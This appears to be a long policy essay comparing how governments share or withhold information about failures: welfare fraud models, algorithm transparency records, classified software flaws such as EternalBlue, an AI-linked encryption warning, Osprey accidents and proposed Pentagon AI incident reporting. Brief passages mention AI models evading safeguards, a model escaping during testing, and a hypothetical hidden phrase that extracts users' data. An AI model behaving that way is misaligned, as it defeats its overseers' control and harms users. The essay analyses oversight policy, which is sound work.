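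The department blacked out the details of which groups the model treated worse, arguing that fraudsters could use this information to game the system. A fraudster applying under a stolen identity could do this by choosing one that the model is less likely to flag, even though honest claimants can't change their age or nationality.

The redactions also removed much of what another public body would want to know. A council building its own fraud model could learn from the released pages that it should test for these disparities, but not how large they were or whom they affected, so it could not easily tell whether its own data had the same problem. The department could still have sent the full analysis to such a council in confidence, but it is unclear whether it has shared the analysis with anyone.

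Further details came out under pressure. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). It has since published its *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025). The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents showing disparities in several pilot tools as well (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). The group also says the department went to court to try to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret.

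### Algorithmic transparency records

Since 2022 British public bodies have had a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for publishing how and why they use an algorithm. Few used it while it was voluntary. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, and that November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*.

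Publication then sped up. There were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a later account on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 and says the government met its target of publishing records for all relevant departmental tools by the end of 2025. An unofficial count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, puts the total at 136 records from 73 public bodies.

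The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025. It left out their associated public bodies, although the standard also applies to those bodies that serve the public directly. Publication remains optional for the wider public sector, such as councils. In February 2026 a minister said the mandatory rollout was still under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable count of the algorithms in use, so the share covered by the records is unknown.

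The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to leave out information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. All of these exemptions could apply to a fraud model. But the DWP has published a record for its advances model, which suggests that a department can describe such a tool without revealing how to evade it.

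The British records, like the American inventories, need not include a history of a system's errors, but a council could use them to find a department with a similar tool and ask how it had performed. The government has said that openness about these tools is meant partly to share innovation across the public sector. But when officials evaluated the records in March 2026, they looked at public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. They did not look at whether any public body had used another's record to avoid a mistake.

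## Classified flaws and the decision to disclose them

The departments behind Robodebt and the British fraud model withheld information without classifying it. Classification is stricter, and an official who discloses classified information can go to prison. The best public evidence of how governments decide whether to lift classification comes from software flaws. When American agencies find a flaw in a product that hospitals, banks and other agencies depend on, they have to choose between warning the maker and keeping the flaw for spying.

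### Who can read a classified report

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classified information in the United States. Information is classified as confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. FOIA's Exemption 1 exempts properly classified reports from public disclosure.

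Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may decide to classify something new, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosing it could cause. But most classified documents are marked that way because they repeat information that was already classified, and anyone who repeats it must carry the markings over. A report on an AI failure inside a classified programme would usually become classified this way, even if nobody had considered whether the failure itself was sensitive.

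The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. This helps only so much, because officials may have a valid reason to classify the same information. An account of how a surveillance tool failed, for example, might embarrass the agency and also help an adversary avoid the tool, and that risk is enough to justify classifying it.

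To read a classified report, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has judged that they need that particular information for official work. A top secret clearance alone does not give access to every top secret report. An official at another agency can argue that they need a report only if they know it exists, and even then they may need access to a secure network to read it.

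The 9/11 Commission found that this system had failed badly before the attacks of 2001. The CIA knew by early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then kept a criminal investigator out of the search for one of them, apparently because she misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence. The damage therefore came partly from secrecy rules and partly from an official's overcautious reading of them.

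The Commission's criticism of need-to-know applies well to AI failures. The principle assumes that the holder of a report can tell in advance who will need it. An intelligence agency that finds a fault in a commercial model may not know which other agencies run the same model, so it can't pick the right readers even if it wants to share. The Commission also pointed out that officials risked punishment for sharing too much and got little reward for sharing well.

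Wider access has risks too. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many people could search, partly because of the push to share information after the September 11 attacks. The State Department responded by cutting off access to its cables on that network.

### Tear lines

A tear line is a compromise between these dangers. The name comes from printing the less sensitive version of a report below a line, so that someone could tear it off and hand it on. Under Intelligence Community Directive 209, from 2012, American intelligence agencies are to write tear lines that carry the substance of a report without revealing its sources and methods. The 9/11 Commission had recommended much the same approach, in which each report would begin in its most shareable form.

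Suppose an intelligence agency uses a commercial AI model to translate intercepted calls, and finds that the model often omits the word "not" when translating from one regional dialect. An asylum office uses the same model to translate interviews, where a missing "not" could lead it to wrongly deny someone protection. The full report is classified because it quotes the intercepts. A tear line, a version of the report written for wider release, could name the product, describe the error and suggest a few test sentences. The asylum office could then check its own transcripts the same day.

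Naming the dialect in the warning might tell its speakers that American intelligence is listening to them. A careful author might write "several languages" instead, which protects the source but leaves the asylum office with far more to check. If the author also removes the product's name, the warning is close to useless. Whoever writes the tear line, the part of the report cleared for wider sharing, therefore needs to know how the recipient will use it, but need-to-know rules tend to keep the two from talking.

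### How agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding what to do with classified warnings about *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake.

The government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence classified until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It released a revised charter in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that the leak had strengthened demands for openness.

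A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the board. They have five to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree.
3. Agencies that disagree try to settle the matter among themselves, with help from technical experts. If they can't, the board votes.
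4. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again each year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it.

The 2017 charter gives seats to ten bodies: the White House budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA sits as part of the Defense Department. The health department has no permanent seat. Agencies without one can take part when a flaw concerns them, but they would have to hear about the flaw first.

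The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. It also considers the government's relations with technology companies and other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

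Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for these judgements. Even Microsoft may not know how many medical devices or bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

The board can also limit disclosure, either by telling other US and allied agencies about a flaw at a classified level or by telling users how to protect themselves without describing it. Both options would let other agencies learn while the flaw stayed secret.

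The process exempts flaws from the board's review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares them under an agreement of its own. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on non-disclosure, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already hold. This seems backwards, because a flaw is more dangerous to leave unfixed when more people know about it.

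### What the published count leaves out

The only official figures published so far cover fiscal year 2023, when agencies disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had decided to keep secret in earlier years.

The one-page document doesn't say how many flaws the board reviewed or kept. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent. If that rate held for the new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures imply about 32 reviews and about three flaws kept. Nobody outside can check this estimate, which also leaves out exempt flaws and any still held from earlier years. The 10 reconsidered flaws show that some had been held.

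It is also unclear how long the board had kept those 10, or what changed its mind. If someone else had started exploiting them, that would help show how often two parties find the same flaw. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, in which one set of flaws typically lasted seven years or more before the maker learned of them or removed them by accident.

The law also requires the government to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the makers then fixed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could not supply this number because the intelligence agencies do not collect it, even though the government debates at length whether to disclose a flaw.

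Congress has written only the reporting duty into law, and a president can change the rest. From 2010 to 2013 the agencies did not follow the process properly, even though it was official policy. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws in those years, and only internally.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run commands on another computer over a network without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and some had worried about what would happen if it got out.

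| Date | What happened | What a hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Until early 2017 | The NSA used the flaw and told nobody outside government | Take general precautions, such as blocking file-sharing traffic from the internet |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its tools | The same |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft released a fix for the versions of Windows it still supported | Install the fix |
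| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | Install the fix urgently |
| 12 May 2017 | Attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked files and demanded a ransom | Disconnect computers |
| By 13 May 2017 | Microsoft released a fix for older versions, including Windows XP | Install the fix on old computers too |

WannaCry spread around the world in hours. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the attack disrupted at least a third of England's 236 health trusts. The health service identified nearly 7,000 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. In five areas, some emergency patients had to travel further for treatment.

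Hospitals had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent them alerts about the fix on 17 March and 28 April. Every infected organisation was running Windows computers that lacked the fix or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. The auditors also found that properly managed firewalls would have protected trusts even without the fix. Before the attack, the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice.

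So by May 2017 the hospitals no longer needed the secret information to protect themselves. They had the fix and two alerts, one of them sent after EternalBlue was public, but many still didn't act. The same thing had happened in earlier attacks that didn't use a stolen spy tool. Starting in November 2008, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier.

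But secrecy did cause some of the harm. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, a hospital that updated its computers even once a year would have had the fix long before WannaCry. Microsoft would also have fixed Windows XP in a routine update, since it supported XP until April 2014. And the attackers would have had to write their own tool instead of using one that the NSA had spent years making reliable.

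Earlier disclosure might have done harm beyond the loss of intelligence. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, so criminals might instead have attacked in 2012, hitting hospitals that were slow to install it. Still, they would probably have done less damage without a ready-made attack tool. I would blame most of the British harm on the missing updates, and blame the NSA for how little time hospitals had to install them. The NSA could also have warned Microsoft sooner, because the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016.

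The public charter was the clearest change on the American side. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to worries about the government hoarding flaws and losing control of its hacking tools. The charter explained the process but did not require the government to disclose any particular flaw sooner.

### Flaws and failures in AI models

The VEP could cover some flaws in AI models. If the NSA discovered a hidden phrase that made a widely used commercial model reveal other users' data, the board would face its usual choice between keeping the phrase secret for use against foreign officials who rely on the model and disclosing it to the developer, which would protect the American agencies that also rely on the model.

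Missing updates would matter less for an AI model that the developer runs on its own computers, since the developer could change it for every customer at once. But anyone who had downloaded a copy would be in the same position as the hospitals. Developers also can't always remove a flaw from a trained model, so attackers might learn from a disclosure about a weakness that stays unfixed for months.

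The process works much less well for failures that don't involve an attacker. The translation model that drops "not" has no security flaw, so nobody would think to report the problem to the board. Even if somebody did, the process would inform the product's maker, not the other agencies that use it.

Agencies in national security therefore depend on their own AI rules. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security, alongside a presidential memorandum. It required agencies to monitor "high-impact" uses of AI, keep an annual inventory of them, and set up ways for staff to report misuse and for the agency to investigate it. These steps would help an agency detect and record its own failures, but the framework did not create a general duty to report them to other agencies. It was also policy, not law, so a later administration could rewrite it without Congress's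 approval.

The federal measures of autumn 2026 don't fill this gap. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure and the ten voluntary practices that the NSA helped write are both addressed to AI companies, not to intelligence agencies whose own use of a model goes wrong.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes national security secrecy harder to supervise. The inner box is the model, whose workings even its developers don't fully understand. The outer box is classification, which keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from seeing how an agency uses the model. An overseer with access to the classified information may still be unable to tell whether a decision was lawful or competent, because the officials who made it may not know why the model recommended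 it.

This is a strong argument about accountability, but it applies less directly to learning between agencies. Cleared staff at another agency can see the classified information in the outer box. The inner box, the model's opacity, matters less than it might seem, because an agency can test for an error without knowing its cause. The asylum office needs to know that the translation model drops a word, but not why. Someone would still have to write the test and send it, which the existing rules allow.

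But the reply works only for agencies with cleared staff, and only for errors that insiders notice. It took an outside lab searching public web data to find the attack on the Education Department's website. Outsiders can't search a classified network that way, so if an agency misses its own mistake there, fewer other people might catch it. Deeks is right that this makes checks inside government more important.

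### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government warned of a classified discovery but gave almost no detail. The NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but did not name the companies, the kinds of encryption or the method.

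On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in detailed guidance, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had weakened them.

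Readers struggled to tell how serious this was. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and by Saturday a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

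The confusion was worse because, by coincidence, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography two days before the warning. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, so a reader who thought the warning was about that research could have concluded that the recommended replacement was flawed and put off the change. One clarifying sentence would have prevented this and told an attacker very little.

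A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he would not say which algorithms it affected. So one cleared agency did warn another abroad, while nearly everyone else who runs encrypted systems had to act on his brief public statement.

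OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. It isn't clear that the VEP board played any part. Private companies found these flaws, and the process covers those found by the government, its contractors or foreign partners.

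The case for withholding the detail is much stronger here than it was for EternalBlue. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no single company can release a fix, and everyone who uses the affected encryption has to replace it, which takes years. The government also told people what to do, and the advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. A hospital can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works.

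An agency does need to know how soon to replace its systems and which to replace first. The people who know more have set different deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by mid-2027, with critical ones earlier. The British agency left its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, and an executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for important systems. The companies may find the change easier because they are rich and run mostly modern software, but an outsider can't tell whether they are hurrying because of what they know.

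Classified flaws may not stay secret for as long as they used to. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, so RAND's figure of seven years or more is probably a poor guide now. Two companies have already found these weaknesses independently, and they said in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

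## Military accident reports and the Pentagon's proposed AI incident programme

After a military aircraft crashes, the US armed services keep much of what investigators learn secret, even if none of it is classified. They rely on the safety privilege, which they say helps them learn from accidents by encouraging witnesses to speak more freely. Some members of Congress now want the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures in a similar way.

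### Two inquiries after a crash

A military service normally runs two inquiries after a serious crash. Safety investigators look for the cause so the service can prevent another accident. Legal investigators gather evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and disciplinary cases, and the service can release their report to families and the press.

Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. The service then may use the witness's statement only to prevent accidents, and not to punish the witness, end their flying career or make them pay for the damage. Investigators can make a similar promise to employees of the companies that built or maintained the aircraft. A mechanic who fitted a part backwards can therefore admit it immediately, and the service can inspect every other aircraft that mechanic has worked on.

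The promise of confidentiality stops legal investigators from reading what the mechanic told the safety team. It doesn't give the mechanic immunity, because legal investigators can still question the mechanic again and prove the mistake from the wreckage or the maintenance log.

The service withholds the confidential statements, the safety investigators' discussions, and their conclusions and recommendations. It gives the legal investigators the factual material, such as flight recordings, maintenance records and tests on the wreckage, and they reach their own view of the cause. This is hard on bereaved families, who may read the public report without knowing whether the confidential one gives a different cause.

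Inside the military, access to privileged information depends mainly on why someone wants it. Commanders, safety staff and people who fly or repair the same kind of aircraft can generally receive it if they need it to prevent accidents, even if they belong to a different service from the one that had the crash. An officer preparing a disciplinary case cannot, even in the same unit.

### Machin and Weber

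The privilege comes mainly from the courts. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a survivor of an Air Force bomber crash sued a manufacturer and sought the Air Force's investigation report as evidence. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Air Force's argument that disclosing statements made in confidence would damage future investigations. It protected those statements, any conclusions based on them, and policy recommendations, but gave the survivor access to the factual findings of the mechanics who had examined the wreckage.

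In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously extended *Machin*'s protection to FOIA requests. Captain Richard Hoover was badly injured in 1973 when he ejected from an Air Force plane after its engine failed, and he sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. When the companies requested the Air Force's records under FOIA, it released the whole record of the legal investigation and the factual part of the safety investigation, but withheld confidential statements by Hoover and by the airman who had maintained his parachute equipment. The Court upheld the refusal under Exemption 5, reasoning that a company should not be able to get through FOIA what it could not get in a lawsuit.

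Neither court tested whether witnesses would have said less without a promise of confidentiality, so the rulings, like the one on the nuclear operators' reports, are weak evidence that candour depends on secrecy. In both cases, the people requesting the reports were outside the government and wanted evidence for a lawsuit, so neither ruling gives the Air Force a reason to withhold such reports from the Navy.

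### The Osprey's accident record

The V-22 Osprey is a good test of whether the services do share accident information, because three of them fly it. The aircraft takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Osprey Joint Program Office, part of Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), manages it for all three services.

Four fatal Osprey accidents have killed 20 service members since 2022, according to *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. GAO counted 18 serious accidents outside combat in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. An accident counts as serious if it kills or permanently disables someone, puts people in hospital for a long stay, does at least $600,000 of damage or destroys an aircraft. The figures in the table come from testimony to Congress by a GAO director, Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*.

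| | Marine Corps | Air Force | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ospreys in June 2025 | 348 | 52 | 29 |
| Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | 8.58 | 50.58 | None since the Navy began flying it in 2021 |
| Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2023–2024 | 13.93 | 88.74 | None |
| Increase | 62 per cent | 75 per cent | – |

The Air Force's Osprey had the highest serious accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years that GAO compared, although the Air Force has so few Ospreys that a handful of accidents can change their rate a lot. Investigators can list several causes for one accident. Of the 242 causes they reported, 138 involved human error in operating the aircraft and 73 involved the failure of a part.

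The defence analyst Laird (2025) disputes this picture in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, arguing that the Osprey's long-run safety record is close to the middle for US military aviation. He blames rising accident rates across several fleets on scarce resources, weaker training and overstretched maintenance. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of period, since a long-run average can hide two bad years. Even if Laird is right about how dangerous the Osprey is, the services may still have failed to share what they knew about it with one another.

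### Warnings the services did not share

GAO found that the Osprey program office and the services had failed in three areas. The first was hazard and accident reports, which they did not proactively send to Osprey units in other services.

An Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard, after a gear broke inside the gearbox that drives one of its rotors. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) describes a NAVAIR review that found 22 cases since 2006 in which impurities in the steel had cracked gears in the Osprey's drivetrain. Three of those gears had failed catastrophically. The program office had assessed the gearbox's risks before the crash but had not shared its findings, according to the accident report that Moldafsky cites. This limited each service's chances to change its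 own guidance and training.

The crew had flown on after several warnings that metal chips were coming loose in the gearbox. If the Air Force had seen the earlier assessments, it might have told its pilots to take those warnings more seriously and land sooner. The case therefore plausibly passes the test of whether a second organisation would have acted differently, although nobody can be sure that this crew would have received a new rule in time or followed it. The Pentagon has since kept Ospreys within 30 minutes of somewhere they can land.

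The second area was emergency procedures. The services held no joint meeting on them from 2020 until May 2025, and crews in one service often didn't hear when another changed its practice. The third was maintenance data on the hundreds of parts the three versions share. When NAVAIR had the logbooks checked in early 2024, the reviewers found more than 40 safety-critical components that were past their approved lifespan.

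GAO made five recommendations to the Defense Department. Two concern how it identifies safety risks and makes sure they are resolved. The other three are to update the agreements under which the services share safety reports, hold regular meetings on emergency procedures, and review its maintenance guidance. The department agreed with all five, but all were still open in July 2026. NAVAIR (2025) published its own review, with 32 recommendations, on the same day as GAO's. The command says it now holds regular progress reviews to improve coordination between the services.

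### Privilege, separate databases or nobody in charge

Privilege explains little of what went wrong with the Osprey. The gearbox assessments were engineering work by the program office, not confidential witness statements, and emergency procedures and maintenance records do not depend on a promise of secrecy. Moldafsky describes all three failures without blaming privilege. Privilege could have affected accident reports, but the services are allowed to share even privileged information for safety purposes.

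It may still have slowed the sharing of information. The Aviationist reports that an Air Force officer told GAO that crews had to "rely on friends in other units" for information, and called accident investigations "a can of worms" where lawyers could get involved and delay the data. A Marine officer described "underground" sharing with the other services. A Navy officer said that a request to the Air Force had to go through both services' safety centres. These officers were probably entitled to much of what they wanted, but informal sharing only helps people who know whom to ask.

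The databases were a bigger obstacle. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that the Army, Navy and Air Force safety centres had built separate systems for their own needs. They had agreed to record 35 facts about each aviation accident in a standard form, but each centre recorded only 11 to 17 of them that way. For example, the centres were supposed to assign each accident to one of 20 categories, but the Army chose up to three from a list of 102. Analysts in the Secretary of Defense's office had to translate the records before they could compare them, which took time and risked introducing errors.

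None of the centres gave that office its data on human factors, which the department regards as the leading cause of accidents. Privilege may have played an indirect part, because conclusions about human error often come from safety investigations and safety centres have reason to guard them. But Army and Air Force officials gave GAO a different explanation, which was that the department's rules did not clearly entitle the Secretary's office to information about causes and nobody had settled whether analysing causes was part of its job.

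A similar lack of ownership best explains the Osprey case. GAO found that nobody was responsible for regularly reviewing safety fixes and telling crews about their progress. The reforms that NAVAIR and the program office began in 2024 focused on the Navy and Marine versions and left out the Air Force's efforts. Units had named inexperienced crews and overworked mechanics among their top safety problems, but the program office excluded these from its process because the services are responsible for personnel and training.

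Even the risks that the office accepted as its own could stay unresolved for years. Of 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey, 17 had been open for six to 14 years. The Navy's review, as TribLive quotes it, found that the office "did not effectively manage or address identified risks in a timely manner". The nuclear regulator had much the same problem before Three Mile Island.

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress set up in 2018, reported in December 2020 that accidents outside combat had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft in fiscal years 2013 to 2018. It recommended a Joint Safety Council to set common standards and analyse data from all the services, and Congress created one in the defence law for fiscal 2022. But common data standards do not ensure that a gearbox warning reaches a particular squadron. The council existed before the crash off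 Japan, yet GAO found two years after the crash that Osprey units were still not routinely receiving one another's safety information.

### The proposed AI incident programme

The May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single programme for reporting AI failures across the Defense Department. The Secretary of Defense would name an official to receive the reports, put them in a standard form, look for patterns, and issue alerts and guidance. The draft says the programme should borrow from existing systems for reporting safety incidents and software flaws.

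It defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- performs much worse or less reliably, in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last category covers near misses, and the second covers most control incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. Unlike California's law, the draft does not require harmless events to meet a threshold of catastrophic risk to be covered. It also covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could affect a mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour, even if they have not yet done so.

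Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected channel. If they reported in good faith, the department could not retaliate or take action against their job or contract "on the basis of that report alone".

That protects the person but not necessarily the statement. If a contractor's engineer admits that the company skipped a test, the draft doesn't clearly stop the department from using the admission, alongside other evidence, in a dispute over the contract. An aviation safety investigator can promise that the department won't do this. The draft also creates no privilege in court and no FOIA exemption. A judge might extend *Machin* to an AI investigation in which officials had promised confidentiality, but a witness could not count on that.

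| | Aviation accidents | House draft on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Separate safety and legal teams | One official oversees reporting, analysis and fixes, with no separate legal inquiry |
| Protection for people who speak up | The service may not use a confidential statement to punish them | The department may not punish them for the report alone |
| Use in court | The privilege protects confidential statements and the safety team's analysis | No new privilege |
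| Public access | The legal report and factual evidence | No new FOIA exemption; an annual report to Congress, mainly unclassified |
| Where the reports go | Each service's own safety centre | A central official |
| Duty to spread lessons | Department policy calls for sharing, but GAO found it irregular for the Osprey | The official issues alerts and guidance "as appropriate" |
| Checking the fix | For the Osprey, GAO found no clear owner | For the most serious category, the department must confirm the fix before continued use |

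The AI programme would improve on the aviation system in the areas that gave the Osprey's managers the most trouble, with a named owner, a common format and a rule that someone must check the most serious fixes. It is weaker on candour, although that may matter less for software. Logs can show what an AI system did even if its operator says nothing, and the draft requires a way for investigators to access them quickly. Logs are less likely to show why a commander trusted the system or why a contractor skipped a test.

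### A near miss under the House draft

Suppose an Army unit uses a commercial AI model to plan supply routes, and the model misreads a bridge's weight limit and routes trucks over it that are too heavy. A sergeant notices before the convoy leaves. This is a near miss, so the Army must report it promptly, though the draft sets no deadline. The Marine Corps uses the same model for its own convoys.

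The official's next steps depend on how they categorise the report. If the incident calls for a response across the department, the official must require a written plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes are in place before the model continues in operational use. If it calls for a response from one programme, the official coordinates whatever measures seem appropriate. If it needs only a local response, the draft requires no coordination, and the Marines might not learn of the incident unless the official later spots a pattern or chooses to send an alert.

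The official may not know that the Marines use the model. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when they decide who needs a classified report. Another part of the draft would set up a registry of AI systems on the department's main AI platforms, including their versions and performance. If the official checked the registry for each new report, the Marine units would be easier to find. But the draft doesn't link the registry to incident reports, and includes it instead in a separate plan to make new models available on those platforms within 30 days of public release.

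If the route planner ran on a classified network, the official would need procedures to protect the information. The draft does not require a less sensitive version for people without clearance, so someone would have to decide to write one. An unclassified alert that the model misreads bridge limits would probably reveal very little.

The draft also applies only to the Defense Department. A civilian emergency agency might use the same model to route relief trucks, but the draft does not require the Pentagon to warn that agency about the model's failures.

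### Contractors' concerns and the bill's progress

Industry's likely objections appear in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) by Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises government contractors. The firm calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and points out that the draft never defines harm. The draft also leaves unclear who must report. The firm thinks that the protection against retaliation may be weaker than contractors would hope, and that companies might hesitate to show the department unfinished models if every weakness could end up in a report.

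That last worry is reasonable. An unfinished model is expected to have faults, and a company that has to report each one may wait to look for them until the model is finished, when problems are more expensive to fix. The draft could require companies to report only serious faults found during development. Narrowing the whole definition would do more damage, because it might exclude near misses like the one at the bridge.

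The draft leaves contractors another reason not to report incidents, because the official who reads a contractor's report can also arrange restrictions on deploying its product. The draft doesn't specify whether such a restriction counts as an "adverse contract action", but a company that loses sales because of its own report will probably see it as one.

The programme was in the defence bill that the House committee approved in June, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the annual defence bill earlier that month over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026), not over AI reporting. The programme was still a proposal going into December 2026, because the two chambers have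 to agree on one text before it can become law. Negotiators can rewrite or drop a provision that only one chamber has passed.

### The Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Pentagon, subject to some other conditions. Four frontier AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, so the bill would probably cover the largest suppliers.

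These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, and report suspected security incidents and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was "material". At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their disclosures were still accurate and complete. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the detailed rules.

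The House programme covers AI inside the Defense Department, so it would probably not cover a model that escaped during a company's own testing, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. The Senate bill seems to cover such an escape. But the company would judge for itself how serious the escape was, as under California's law, and it could take weeks to decide that the escape was material before the seven days began.

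The Senate bill's stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon's own systems, missions, people and supply chains. A report might prompt the Pentagon to restrict a model or question its supplier, but a civilian agency using the same model would probably depend on the Pentagon or the supplier to warn it.

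## Medical device reports the US regulator kept out of public view

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept millions of reports of medical device failures in a closed database for about 20 years, then published them in June 2019. The release comes close to a before-and-after test of secrecy, because doctors and researchers had drawn conclusions from the public reports before they could see the closed ones.

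### Two routes for reporting a failure

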